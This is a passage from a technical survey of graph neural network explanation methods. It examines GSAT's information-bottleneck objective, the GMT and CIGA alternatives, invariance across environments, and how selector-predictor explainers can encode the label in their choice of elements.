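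Ordinary attention multiplies each edge's message by a fixed weight. As with L2X's soft masks, a low weight does not block the message, because the predictor can learn to amplify it. If every weight is above zero, however small, the weighted graph has the same edges as the original, so one can reconstruct the original from it. I(S;X) then equals H(X), the entropy of the whole input.

The predictor cannot undo a random draw in this way. If an edge is missing from the sampled graph, the predictor has no signal to amplify, and the sampled graph contains no sign of whether the edge was dropped or never existed. A model without noise can still include the compression penalty in its loss, but the penalty no longer bounds any information. It only pulls the weights towards 0.7, where the predictor can still read them. In the GSAT paper's comparisons on the Spurious-Motif graphs, removing the noise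 harmed the explanations more than removing the penalty did.

Noise alone doesn't create an information bottleneck. PGExplainer and GraphMask, two post hoc methods for graphs, also draw random masks, but Miao and colleagues point out that they use the randomness to make a search over subgraphs trainable by gradients. Both methods then penalise the size of the mask, which pulls the keep probabilities towards 0.

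### What remains visible at 70%

In the example above, a single edge carried the evidence, and the predictor received 0.49 bits. If several edges always appear together, any one of them reveals the same bit, so the predictor misses the evidence only if all of them are dropped. At p = 0.7, it receives 0.78 bits with two such edges, 0.91 bits with three and 0.99 bits with five. The part of the compression term that training can change is zero in all these cases.

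The bound is still valid because its constant includes the missing information. The prior joins pairs of nodes at random, but GSAT's selector can only remove edges, so it cannot make a pair without an edge look connected. Each such pair therefore adds −ln(1 − r), or 1.20 nats, to the bound, whatever the selector's settings. A molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds has 170 unbonded pairs, which contribute about 205 nats if each pair is counted once.

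A large background can therefore remain recognisable. A Ladder with 11 rungs contains ten squares and a Tree contains none, so a single surviving square is enough to rule out a Tree. Each square survives with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. Five of the ten share no edges with one another, so the chance that at least one square survives is at least about 75%. The hub of a Wheel with ten spokes keeps about seven of them. Node attributes remain fully visible because the mask acts only on edges. A predictor can count the chlorine atoms in a molecule even when the selector has dropped all their bonds.

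Redundant evidence may also be missing from the explanation. Suppose ten of a graph's 50 edges are each sufficient to predict the label, and all have p = 0.7. Adding one of them helps only when the other nine are absent, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 draws. Its benefit b is practically zero, so its keep probability stays at 0.70. The predictor can almost always determine the label from these edges, but the ranking does not distinguish them from irrelevant ones.

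In GSAT, the predictor receives the sampled graph, but the explanation is only the part of it with high p. An edge outside the explanation may have reached the predictor in 70% of the draws. This weakens one of the arguments for built-in explanations, that the predictor receives only the selected part.

### Random and deterministic selectors

*Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (2020), by Yu, Xu and colleagues, applied the same objective to subgraphs before GSAT, with a selector that makes no random choice. The difference shows up in the identity

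I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X).

If the input fixes the selection, H(S|X), the randomness of the selection for a given graph, is zero, and the compression term reduces to the entropy H(S). The only way to lower it is then to make the selected parts vary less across the dataset. GSAT can lower the term by raising H(S|X).

Miao and colleagues argue that keeping the entropy H(S) low favours small parts, because there are fewer small graphs than large ones. There are 190 ways to choose two edges out of 20, so the choice has an entropy of at most 7.6 bits. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten, which raises the limit to 17.5 bits. Larger parts don't always have higher entropy. A large part that looks the same in every graph has an entropy of zero, and in the Spurious-Motif example the motif and the larger background both carried 1.58 bits. But when the selector has many possible parts to choose from, it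 can easily keep the entropy low by selecting a small one, even if the true explanation is large.

GSAT also trains faster than the method of Yu and colleagues, partly because its penalty is a formula in p and requires no estimator. Yu and colleagues train an additional network, in a loop inside the main training loop, to estimate the mutual information between the selected subgraph and the input. When Miao and colleagues ran this method on a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV, 100 epochs took about 150 hours, compared with about 15 minutes for GSAT.

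A deterministic selector has one advantage for explanation. If its mask contains only zeros and ones, the explanation is the same subgraph that the predictor receives, with no edges at intermediate values such as 0.7.

### Averaged weights and averaged predictions

With random selection, the natural prediction for a graph is the average of the predictor's outputs over all the subgraphs the selector might draw. Chen and colleagues call this average the subgraph multilinear extension. For a graph with two edges, a and b, and a predictor f, it is

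F = (1 − p_a)(1 − p_b) f(neither) + p_a(1 − p_b) f(a only) + (1 − p_a)p_b f(b only) + p_a p_b f(both).

F has this name because it changes linearly when one probability varies and the others stay fixed. A graph with m edges has 2^m subgraphs, so computing F exactly for just 30 edges requires over a billion evaluations. According to Chen and colleagues, existing methods avoid this by running the predictor once, on a graph with the keep probabilities as edge weights. This weighted graph is the average of the sampled graphs, but its prediction generally differs from the average of their predictions.

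Two edges are enough to show the difference. Take three nodes in a row, joined by a and b. Every node starts with the value 1, and in each of two rounds it replaces its value with the weighted sum of its neighbours' values. The predictor's score is the total at the end, which works out as

2w_a² + 2w_b² + 2w_a w_b

for edge weights w_a and w_b. Let both keep probabilities be 0.5.

| Edges present | Probability | Score |
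|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |
| a only | 0.25 | 2 |
| b only | 0.25 | 2 |
| Both | 0.25 | 6 |

The average score is 2.5. With the averaged weights of 0.5 on both edges, the score is 1.5. If the model predicts House for scores above 2 and Cycle otherwise, the average score gives House but the averaged weights give Cycle.

The error comes from the squared terms. In two rounds of messages, a signal can cross edge a and return, so it is multiplied by w_a twice. A weight that is always 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average of w_a² is p_a. Squaring the average weight gives p_a² instead. The product w_a w_b causes no error because the two draws are independent. With one round, no edge repeats, so the two calculations agree. Chen and colleagues prove that a linear graph network with more than one weighted round cannot match the average, and they expect larger errors in networks with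 nonlinear layers.

The criticism applies fully to GSAT when a forward pass uses each edge's probability as its weight. *i-WiViG* (2025), a paper on image classification with graphs, also describes GSAT this way. In training, however, Miao and colleagues draw fresh random weights for every pass. If the draws were true coin flips, the average score over many passes in the example would be 2.5, the correct value. But GSAT uses soft weights at temperature 1, so an edge with p = 0.5 gets a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the average score is about 1.83. GSAT's training therefore has part of the error, but less than the criticism implies.

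Training can average either the losses or the predictions over draws. The prediction term derived earlier averages the cross-entropy losses, and a single coin-flip draw per pass estimates it without bias. Chen and colleagues start from the information in the whole graph and obtain the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction, which is never higher than the average loss. Suppose one draw gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average loss is 1.20 nats, whereas the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.69 nats. Averaging predictions lets good draws compensate for bad ones, so training may push the selector less strongly to make the decisive edges certain.

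### Sampling several subgraphs

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Graph Multilinear neT (GMT), which has two versions. One version, GMT-lin, applies the weights in only one round of messages, which removes the squared terms. But the other rounds run on the unweighted graph, so an edge that the selector has dropped can still affect the prediction.

GMT-sam draws t subgraphs, runs the predictor on each and averages the outputs. Each edge is either fully present or absent in a subgraph, and only the gradients use a soft approximation. The theory averages label probabilities, but the published algorithm averages logits, the scores from which a network calculates its probabilities.

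According to a theorem, the average for each label over t draws is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − e^(−tε²/4). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 1,200 draws, but the sensitivity test used at most 200. This bound is for the worst case, and the actual error is smaller, since the standard deviation of a probability averaged over 100 draws is at most 0.05. More draws do not always help. Early in training, the keep probabilities are close to random, so every subgraph receives a similar gradient. Chen and colleagues report that this noise can mislead the network or slow its learning.

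Because repeated sampling is slow, GMT-sam has a second stage that freezes the selector and trains a new predictor with the keep probabilities as edge weights. The paper criticises this same shortcut, but it is easier to defend here because the new predictor learns from weighted graphs from the start and the selector no longer depends on the predictor's gradients. Still, the final model does not average predictions over subgraphs, so the theorem covers only the first stage.

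### A test of sensitivity to the weights

Chen and colleagues also define counterfactual fidelity, a measure of faithfulness. Suppose the true label probabilities of two graphs differ by at least δ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The model has counterfactual fidelity if its predictions for two such graphs always differ by at least some fixed positive fraction of δ. If its predictions are always within η of the true probabilities, the predictions for the two graphs differ by at least δ − 2η, so the fraction is at least 1 − 2η/δ.

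The theorem for GMT-sam is also meant to establish this property, but its proof has a gap. The proof shows that the sampled average is close to the model's own exact average, but the property requires predictions close to the true label probabilities. For example, a predictor that gives every graph the same probabilities matches its own exact average with a single draw, even though it is not sensitive to any change in its input.

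Nobody knows the true probabilities for real graphs, so a simpler practical test replaces the attention scores with random ones that have the same mean and standard deviation, and measures how far the predictions move on average. Chen and colleagues ran it on BA-2Motifs, artificial graphs in which a house or a five-node cycle determines the label, and on Mutag, molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. GSAT's predictions moved only a third to a half as much as those of GMT-sam, with either 10 or 100 draws. GSAT also scored lower than both versions of GMT on Spurious-Motif.

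This is good evidence that GSAT's predictions depend less on its attention weights, but it doesn't show whether the weights are on the right edges. A model that put all its attention on the background and predicted from it would also change its predictions when the weights changed, and would score well.

The Spurious-Motif graphs allow a direct check. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results with GIN, a graph network that sums the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Explanation AUC is the chance that a relevant edge ranks above an irrelevant one, so random guessing gives 50%. Again, b is the share of training graphs in which the motif has its matching background.

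| Measure (%) | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation AUC, GSAT | 74.49 | 72.95 | 65.25 |
| Explanation AUC, GMT-lin | 76.06 | 76.50 | 80.57 |
| Explanation AUC, GMT-sam | 85.50 | 84.67 | 73.49 |
| Accuracy, GSAT | 47.45 | 43.57 | 45.39 |
| Accuracy, GSAT with a new predictor | 46.54 | 45.09 | 47.76 |
| Accuracy, GMT-sam before the second stage | 46.85 | 48.82 | 46.77 |
| Accuracy, GMT-sam after the second stage | 60.09 | 54.34 | 55.83 |

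GMT-sam ranks the motif's edges better than GSAT at every b. Most of its gain in accuracy appears only after the second stage, and the same retraining hardly helps GSAT. These results fit the claim that sampling trains a better selector. But the simpler GMT-lin gives better explanations than GMT-sam at b = 0.9, and also on SynMol, a chemistry benchmark (96.17% against 93.93%). A closer approximation to the averaged prediction evidently does not always produce a better ranking of edges.

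The size of GMT-sam's advantage over GSAT also depends on whose GSAT results one uses. With PNA, a network that combines several summaries of each node's neighbours, Chen and colleagues measured explanation AUCs of 79.76% for GSAT and 86.58% for GMT-sam at b = 0.7, and 80.70% and 85.26% at b = 0.9. Miao and colleagues had reported 86.94% and 88.66% for GSAT with the same type of network, both higher than either GMT-sam figure.

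## The proof that spurious patterns are excluded, and its assumptions

GSAT's keep probabilities rank edges by how much they help prediction on the training data, and a background that usually matches the label helps too. Miao and colleagues offer a theorem to show that the information bottleneck nevertheless excludes such a background. They assume that every input X contains a part S* for which

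Y = f(S*) + ε,

where f is an invertible function and ε is random noise independent of X. They conclude that, for any β from 0 to 1, choosing S = S* maximises I(S;Y) − β I(S;X).

Because f is invertible, f(S*) uniquely determines S*. The noise ε is independent of X, so nothing in the input, including the background, helps predict it. The theorem assumes no limit on how strongly the background correlates with the label in training.

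### The proof

Two identities introduced earlier are enough to rewrite the objective:

I(S;X) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S|Y) and I(S;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|S).

Both hold for a random selector too, as long as its draws are unrelated to Y. Substituting them gives

I(S;Y) − β I(S;X) = (1 − β) I(X;Y) − (1 − β) I(X;Y|S) − β I(X;S|Y).

The quantity (1 − β) I(X;Y) is the same for every selection. I(X;Y|S) is the missing information, which is the information about the label that the input has and the selection lacks. I(X;S|Y) is the superfluous information. Neither can be negative, so no selection can score above (1 − β) I(X;Y), and any selection with nothing missing and nothing superfluous achieves that score.

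It remains to show that S* is such a selection. S* leaves out nothing that X reveals about Y, because someone who knows S* is uncertain about Y only because of ε, and X does not predict ε. To show that S* contains no superfluous information, Miao and colleagues invert the equation to get S* = f⁻¹(Y − ε). They argue that, since ε is independent of X, S* carries no information about X for someone who already knows Y. This step fails if there is noise, but it is correct without noise because S* is then a function of Y.

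### Scores in the motif example

The simplified Spurious-Motif graphs satisfy the assumptions, since each label has exactly one motif and no noise. With b = 0.9, the decomposition gives these scores:

| Selected part | Missing bits, I(X;Y\|S) | Superfluous bits, I(X;S\|Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.02 − 1.58β |
| Motif | 0 | 0 | 1.58(1 − β) |
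| Motif and background | 0 | 0.57 | 1.58 − 2.15β |

The motif beats the background by 0.57 bits at every β. It beats the whole graph by 0.57β and the empty selection by 1.58(1 − β), so it is the best of the four selections for every β strictly between 0 and 1. It ties with the whole graph at β = 0 and with the empty selection at β = 1.

When β is small, the motif scores only slightly better than the whole graph. GSAT's weight for a graph with 50 edges is 0.02, and at that weight the motif's advantage is about 0.011 bits. The objective still ranks the two correctly, but a small error in either of the bounds used for training could reverse the order.

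### One pattern per label

Invertibility is a strong requirement. Together with the absence of noise, it means that all inputs with the same label contain the same pattern, so all photographs labelled "cow" would have to contain an identical cow.

The datasets in the GSAT paper do not all meet this condition. On Mutag, Miao and colleagues count two groups, –NO₂ and –NH₂, as correct explanations for the same label. Their MNIST graphs come from handwritten digits, and people write a 7 in many ways. They also list both –OH and –NH₂ as groups that make a molecule soluble.

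If several patterns share a label, S* carries superfluous information about which pattern is present. Suppose there are eight equally common chemical groups, four that make a molecule soluble and four that make it insoluble. Each molecule also has one of two equally common scaffolds (the frame to which the groups attach), and the scaffold matches the label 90% of the time. The table gives the scores for these invented numbers.

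| Selected part | I(S;Y) | I(S;X) | Score | Score at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The true group | 1 | 3 | 1 − 3β | 0.10 |
| The scaffold | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 − β | 0.23 |
| The true group, but only in insoluble molecules | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2β | 0.40 |

The spurious scaffold scores better than the true group when β is above about 0.23, because it uses a third as many bits, although it predicts the label less well. The last row scores better still, at least up to a β of about 0.47. Its selector selects nothing for soluble molecules, and the predictor treats an empty selection as a sign of solubility. A chemist would learn from it which groups prevent dissolving, but nothing about –OH.

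### Noisy labels

The following counterexample to the theorem is an original calculation, not a published result. Let S* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let f leave it unchanged, and let ε be 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, independently of X. The label Y = S* + ε is then 0, 1 or 2. Labels 0 and 2 reveal S* exactly. Label 1 occurs half the time and leaves a 10% chance that S* was 0, which is an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. On average, then, H(S*|Y) ≈ 0.23 bits and

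I(S*;Y) ≈ 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 bits.

S* carries 1 bit about the input, so the true pattern scores about 0.77 − β, while the empty selection scores 0. For any β above 0.77, the empty selection scores higher, even though every assumption of the theorem holds.

The error is in the claim that I(X;S*|Y) = 0. Since X contains S*, this quantity equals H(S*|Y), which is 0.23 bits here. The noise ε is independent of the input overall, but not among inputs with the same label. If Y = 1, then ε = 1 exactly when S* = 0.

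The theorem can also fail at smaller values of β. At β = 0.5, the true pattern S* scores 0.266. A selector that shows the pattern only when S* = 1, and even then omits it at random 1% of the time, scores 0.268, so S* is not the maximiser.

A low β avoids the worst of these failures. As long as the background adds no information about the label beyond S*, no selection is more informative about the label than S*. With a low enough β, S* therefore ranks above any selection that predicts less well, such as the scaffold. But lowering β also shrinks the margin by which S* outranks the whole input. The choice of β therefore trades the risk of replacing the true pattern with a spurious one that has a smaller penalty against the risk of keeping both.

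### Selections that tie

Even where the proof is valid, it shows that S* is a maximiser but not that it is unique. At b = 1, where the training data give no way to tell the background from the motif, the background and the whole graph also score 1.58(1 − β).

Ties also occur at b = 0.9. A selector that shows every Cycle and House but leaves Crane graphs blank still identifies all three labels with 1.58 bits, so it reaches the ceiling. A selector that recognises the motif can also reach it by encoding the label in otherwise meaningless elements. The statement that optimising the objective extracts only S* is therefore stronger than the theorem, even for noiseless data.

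### From the objective to the trained model

The theorem concerns the optimum of the true objective, but training minimises the loss L, which also contains the predictor gap and the prior gap. The earlier example with a badly chosen prior satisfied every assumption of the theorem, yet L ranked the background above the motif.

The theorem concerns the S that the predictor receives, which in GSAT is a sampled graph that still contains most of the background. It does not cover the edge ranking that GSAT produces as its explanation.

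A predictor given only the motif could classify every Spurious-Motif graph correctly, in both the training and test sets. GSAT's accuracy stayed below 50% in the GMT paper's tests with GIN, so the trained models were evidently far from the optimum the theorem describes.

### Two ways a background can follow the label

Other researchers hold that a single pool of training data is generally not enough to exclude spurious patterns. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called CIGA and describes two causal set-ups. In both, a hidden variable C produces the true pattern and also determines the label Y. A second hidden variable, called B here, produces the background and depends on the environment E, the circumstances of data collection.

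| Set-up | What determines the label | What determines the background |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informative invariant features (FIIF) | C | C and E |
| Partially informative invariant features (PIIF) | C | Y and E |

Under FIIF, the background adds no information about the label once C is known. For example, cows stand on grass because they are cows, however an annotator later labels the photograph. Under PIIF, the background depends on the label. If a doctor judges a mole malignant and then places a ruler beside it before photographing it, the ruler is evidence of the doctor's judgement even when the mole looks harmless.

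The two set-ups differ only if the label is noisy, although the formulas in the CIGA paper omit the noise. If C determines Y exactly, a background that depends on Y adds no information about Y beyond what C provides. In their PIIF experiments, Chen and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels and made the node attributes follow the flipped labels.

The GSAT theorem covers only FIIF because it requires ε to be independent of the whole input, and a background that follows a noisy label helps to predict ε. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the graph information bottleneck works only under FIIF. Even this conclusion is too broad, since the noisy-label counterexample above is also a case of FIIF. Chen and colleagues also write the bottleneck objective with a trade-off coefficient of 1, at which selecting nothing is always optimal.

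Under PIIF the bottleneck can fail at every price. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, use artificial "two-piece graphs" to study this set-up. Each graph has one of two labels and joins a true pattern to a background. In one of their examples, the true pattern points to the wrong label 25% of the time. The background does so 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in another, or 15% in the pooled data. If one ignores how the two pieces join, the bottleneck scores for the pooled data are:

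| Selected part | I(S;Y) | I(S;X) | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pattern | 0.19 | 1 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Background | 0.39 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.49 | 1.91 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

When β is below about 0.11, the best of these selections includes both the true pattern and the background. Between there and 0.39, the best is the background alone, and above 0.39 it is to select nothing. The true pattern alone is never the best selection, because it predicts the label less well than the background and incurs the same penalty.

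### CIGA's alternative

CIGA looks for the part that graphs with the same label have in common. Chen and colleagues train the selector to maximise I(S;Y) while requiring S to share as much information as possible with the part selected from another graph of the same class. They reason that two House graphs from different environments have the same motif but different backgrounds.

The solution provably depends only on the true pattern if the hidden variables can be recovered from the graph and every training environment supplies the same number of examples. One version of the method also requires knowing the size of the true pattern. The other replaces this requirement with the assumption that the true pattern C varies no more within a class Y than the background B does (H(C|Y) ≤ H(B|Y)).

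Taken literally, however, the condition does not distinguish between selections. CIGA draws the second graph at random from the same class. If the two draws are independent, then given the label, one graph provides no information about the other, and the shared information is zero for any selection. The proof relies on a strict inequality that does not hold in this case. In practice, CIGA uses a contrastive loss, which makes the selected parts similar within a class and different between classes. This is a sensible way to find a common motif, but the theorem does not guarantee its result.

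The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. On a version of Spurious-Motif with a bias of 0.9, the second version of CIGA reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for standard training. A model trained on shuffled data, in which training and test graphs come from the same distribution, reached 88.7%, so CIGA recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. On a drug dataset whose test molecules came from different assays than the training molecules, the graph bottleneck method of Yu and colleagues had a classification AUC of 63.0%, below standard training at 71.8% and CIGA at 73.2%. This result is weak evidence about the theory of the bottleneck, because Chen and colleagues attribute the method's unstable training to the difficulty of estimating I(S;X).

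### Data from several environments

If the training data record which environment each example came from, one can test whether a part predicts the label equally well in every environment. In the two-piece example, the true pattern matches the label in 75% of graphs in both environments, while the background matches it in 90% in one environment and 80% in the other. The background is the better predictor in both, but only the true pattern predicts the label equally well across them. Invariant rationalization applies this kind of test to text.

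*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) states as a lemma that the causal part gives the same label probabilities in every environment, while adding spurious parts generally changes them. The proof assumes that the causal part determines the label through a fixed function. If that function leaves no noise, the claim about adding spurious parts is wrong, because a graph with a House motif is labeled House whatever its background. The whole graph then also passes the stability test. Stability excludes the background alone as an explanation, but excluding the motif and background together still requires something like the compression term.

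*Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) makes the selected part independent of the environment and adds the condition that the discarded part be independent of the label. This added condition is close to comprehensiveness and suits data in which the true background is independent of the label. On Spurious-Motif, it would have the same drawback as comprehensiveness.

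Environment labels are often unavailable. Chen and colleagues point out in the CIGA paper that dividing graphs into meaningful environments takes expert knowledge, and that random divisions tend not to help. In a later paper, they prove that pooled data can make the problem unsolvable. Suppose the true pattern gives the wrong label 20% of the time in each of two environments, while the background gives the wrong label 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, each is wrong 20% of the time. Swapping the roles of the true pattern and the background would not change the pooled data, so any method that succeeds in one case must fail in the other.

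This result applies to GSAT and to any other method that receives only pooled data. It does not contradict the GSAT theorem in the noise-free case, because there the true pattern is the part that always predicts the label correctly. The assumption that one part determines the label perfectly makes the true pattern identifiable without environment labels.

Generating artificial environments does not solve the problem either. DIR, the method of Wu and colleagues, combines each selected part with backgrounds from other graphs and keeps the label of the selected part. If the selector has mistaken the background for the motif, this randomises the true pattern. In the example with error rates of 25% and 15%, the true pattern's error rate rises from 25% to 50% in the new graphs while the background's stays at 15%, so the background looks even more reliable by comparison.

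Chen and colleagues therefore propose two assumptions. The first is that every spurious part changes its relation to the label between at least two training environments, while the true part's relation stays fixed. The second is that the same part, whether true or spurious, has the stronger link with the label in every environment, which excludes cases like the 20% example. Their method, GALA, trains an assistant model in the ordinary way and divides the graphs into those the model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. GALA then looks for the part that graphs of the same class share across the two groups.

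In the 25% and 15% example, an assistant that has learned the background puts all graphs with a matching background in one group and the rest in another. The true pattern is right 75% of the time in both groups, so it looks stable. But if the assistant has learned the true pattern, the same procedure makes the background look stable. GALA thus replaces environment labels with an assumption about which pattern an ordinary network learns.

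### When the true part can be identified

Tan, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, prove an identification result that uses no environments. Their model, DeepIn, multiplies the input by a matrix before the neural network, and training penalises the matrix's rows and columns. If a column shrinks to zero, the model ignores the corresponding variable. The probability that DeepIn finds the correct numbers of variables, of combinations of variables and of network weights approaches 1 as the data grow, under conditions that include a minimum strength for every real effect.

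Tan and colleagues, however, define the important variables as those needed for the best approximation of the target function. Under PIIF, a function that predicts the label from the whole input needs the background, so a perfect selection method would keep the background. DeepIn also chooses one set of variables for the whole dataset, whereas GSAT chooses a different part of each input. The result supports the claim that pooled data can be used to identify what is needed for prediction, but it does not show that the selected variables determine the label.

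A single dataset generally does not determine a complete causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. In *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, Montagna (2025) proves that additional data from only two environments are enough to recover the graph if the causal mechanisms stay the same and the noise is Gaussian and differs sufficiently between environments. The mechanisms may be arbitrary nonlinear functions. But the variables must already be given, as they are in a table of measurements and are not in the raw pixels of an image.

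Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model with Gaussian noise that resembles PIIF. The label depends on k invariant directions of a d-dimensional input, and the remaining, spurious directions follow the label with a strength that can vary between environments. If that strength is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant directions. If the environments differ in enough ways to expose every spurious direction, the invariant directions can be identified, except in special cases where effects cancel exactly.

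That guarantee requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 for 20 dimensions with 4 invariant ones. Fewer may be enough if the data have more structure. The amount of data also depends on how different the environments are. With γ as the size of the largest differences, and if every spurious direction varies on a similar scale, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

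k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the differences therefore cuts the requirement to a quarter, while doubling the number of environments only halves it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four environments and 20 features, four of them invariant. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features among those selected rose from 20% to 100%. At 0.1, the method did no better than random selection, which would also give 20% on average.

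Their image experiments are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was higher with "high diversity" than with "low diversity", but the high-diversity setting also removed the bias that the environments shared. Accuracy rose from 68% to 84% with standard training, which ignores environments, and from 74% to 86% with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses them. Most of the gain may therefore come from weaker bias in the training data.

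They also show that identification may be possible in principle but too slow in practice. They construct cases with two environments and a single invariant direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate amount of data. Any fast algorithm that found it from the same data would also solve a statistical problem they assume to be hard. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that ordinary datasets are this difficult. In their experiments on artificial data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search is practical when choosing 4 features out of 20, which gives 4,845 combinations, but not when choosing among the edges of a 50-edge graph, which has more than 10¹⁵ possible selections.

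## Explanations that encode the label

A selector receives the whole input, so it can infer the label and encode it in its choice of elements. The predictor then outputs the correct label from elements unrelated to it. More data or a better search would not prevent this, because such a selection can be an exact optimum of the training objective.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained L2X on the MNIST digits and let it keep one pixel out of 784. One pixel's value cannot distinguish ten digits, but the model reached 96.0% accuracy because its selector classified each digit and selected a pixel that the predictor had learned to associate with that digit. Choosing one of 784 positions can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and identifying a digit takes only about 3.3 bits.

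### One element can be optimal

Jethani and colleagues proved that the objective rewards this. Suppose the input determines the label and has at least as many elements as there are classes. If the selector and predictor train together with a penalty that grows with the number of selected elements, the optimal selector never keeps more than one. The proof assigns each class its own element, which the selector shows whenever it recognises that class. A similar construction works for noisy labels, in which each combination of selected elements can represent a different set of label probabilities. An input of 784 pixels allows 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

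Pricing bits instead of elements does not help. Suppose the label has no noise and the selector shows one particular element, with fixed content, for each label. S and Y then determine each other, so I(S;Y) = I(S;X) = H(Y), and the selection scores

I(S;Y) − β I(S;X) = (1 − β) H(Y).

This score equals the ceiling in the GSAT theorem. The true pattern matches it when each label has exactly one pattern, but scores lower than the code when several patterns share a label. In the earlier example of eight chemical groups, a selector that encodes solubility by choosing between two irrelevant atoms scores 0.70 at β = 0.3, well above every selection in the table.

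In label encoding, a different atom or pixel stands for each class, so the compressed code can still convey the label itself. Restricting the code to parts of the input was supposed to prevent this.

The choice of elements can also hide part of the reasoning. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the more informative next test. A selector can show the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which test it receives, so the selector can omit troponin and select one fewer element, even though troponin matters for every patient. Jethani and colleagues prove that the optimal selection always omits such branching variables when each branch uses a distinct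 set of features. On three artificial datasets with one branching variable, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of examples and INVASE for 38% to 47%. They attribute INVASE's nonzero rate to incomplete optimisation, and L2X's to a limit k large enough to include the variable.

### Predictors trained on random selections

A standard way to check an explanation is to train a new model on the selected parts of the input and measure its accuracy. But the new model can also learn to predict the label from which parts were selected. Jethani and colleagues therefore proposed EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random selections. Each part has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the input, so the selection carries no information about the label. With enough data and a flexible network, the evaluator learns the true label probabilities for any set of visible values.

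On the digits, EVAL-X's accuracy was 11.4% when given the pixels L2X chose, hardly better than guessing. With the pixels INVASE chose, it was 50.3%, although INVASE's own predictor reached 93.1%.

Their remedy, REAL-X, uses the same kind of predictor during training. The predictor learns only from random selections, and the selector learns to choose elements that lower this predictor's loss, with a penalty for each element chosen. Since the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, it cannot learn a code from them. On the digits, REAL-X's own accuracy was 93.8%, and EVAL-X's accuracy on REAL-X's selections was 86.7%. REAL-X also selected the branching variable in every example of the three artificial datasets.

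They also trained the methods to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. EVAL-X's accuracy was only 52% to 54% on the selections of the three jointly trained methods, one of which used the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 images by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' average ranks were between 2.29 and 3.57. This difference is large, although there were only two raters.

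REAL-X was less precise than INVASE on the first artificial dataset, where 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. It also doesn't stop a selector from leaving out evidence against the label. Suppose a film review contains three words of praise and two of criticism, and the majority determines the label. The REAL-X predictor is most confident when it receives only the praise, so training rewards the selector for leaving out the criticism. The selected words are real evidence, but the choice of which words to show depends on all five.

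Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in EVAL-X in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Using only a classifier's predicted label, they chose the words in each film review most strongly associated with that label. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, above the cut-off for detecting encoding. A second method, which combined several models by majority vote, also passed both of EVAL-X's measures once the explanations were at least 50 words long.

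Let x_m be the values that a selection m shows. EVAL-X estimates p(y|x_m), the label probabilities given these values alone. A predictor trained with the selector can instead use p(y|x_m, the selector chose m). If the two probabilities differ, the choice of m gives information about the label that the visible values do not. EVAL-X can still give a high score in this case, as long as the visible values also predict the label well.

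Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) address this in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They add a second model that estimates the mutual information between the selected mask and the label, according to *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026). A mask encodes the label if it adds information about the label once the visible values are known. Dependence between the mask and the label isn't enough to show this, because a selector that doesn't encode the label might still highlight the loop at the bottom of a 6 and the loop at the top of a 9, and the position would then reveal the digit.

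### Anchor sets

Azzolin and colleagues extended the argument to graphs. They define an anchor set as a set of nodes, one for each label, that appear in every graph. Because these nodes are always present, they don't help predict the label. The authors prove that for noiseless labels, the expected loss is as low as possible when the selector shows the anchor assigned to the correct label and the predictor reads the label off that anchor. The theorem covers GSAT, GMT-lin and three other graph models.

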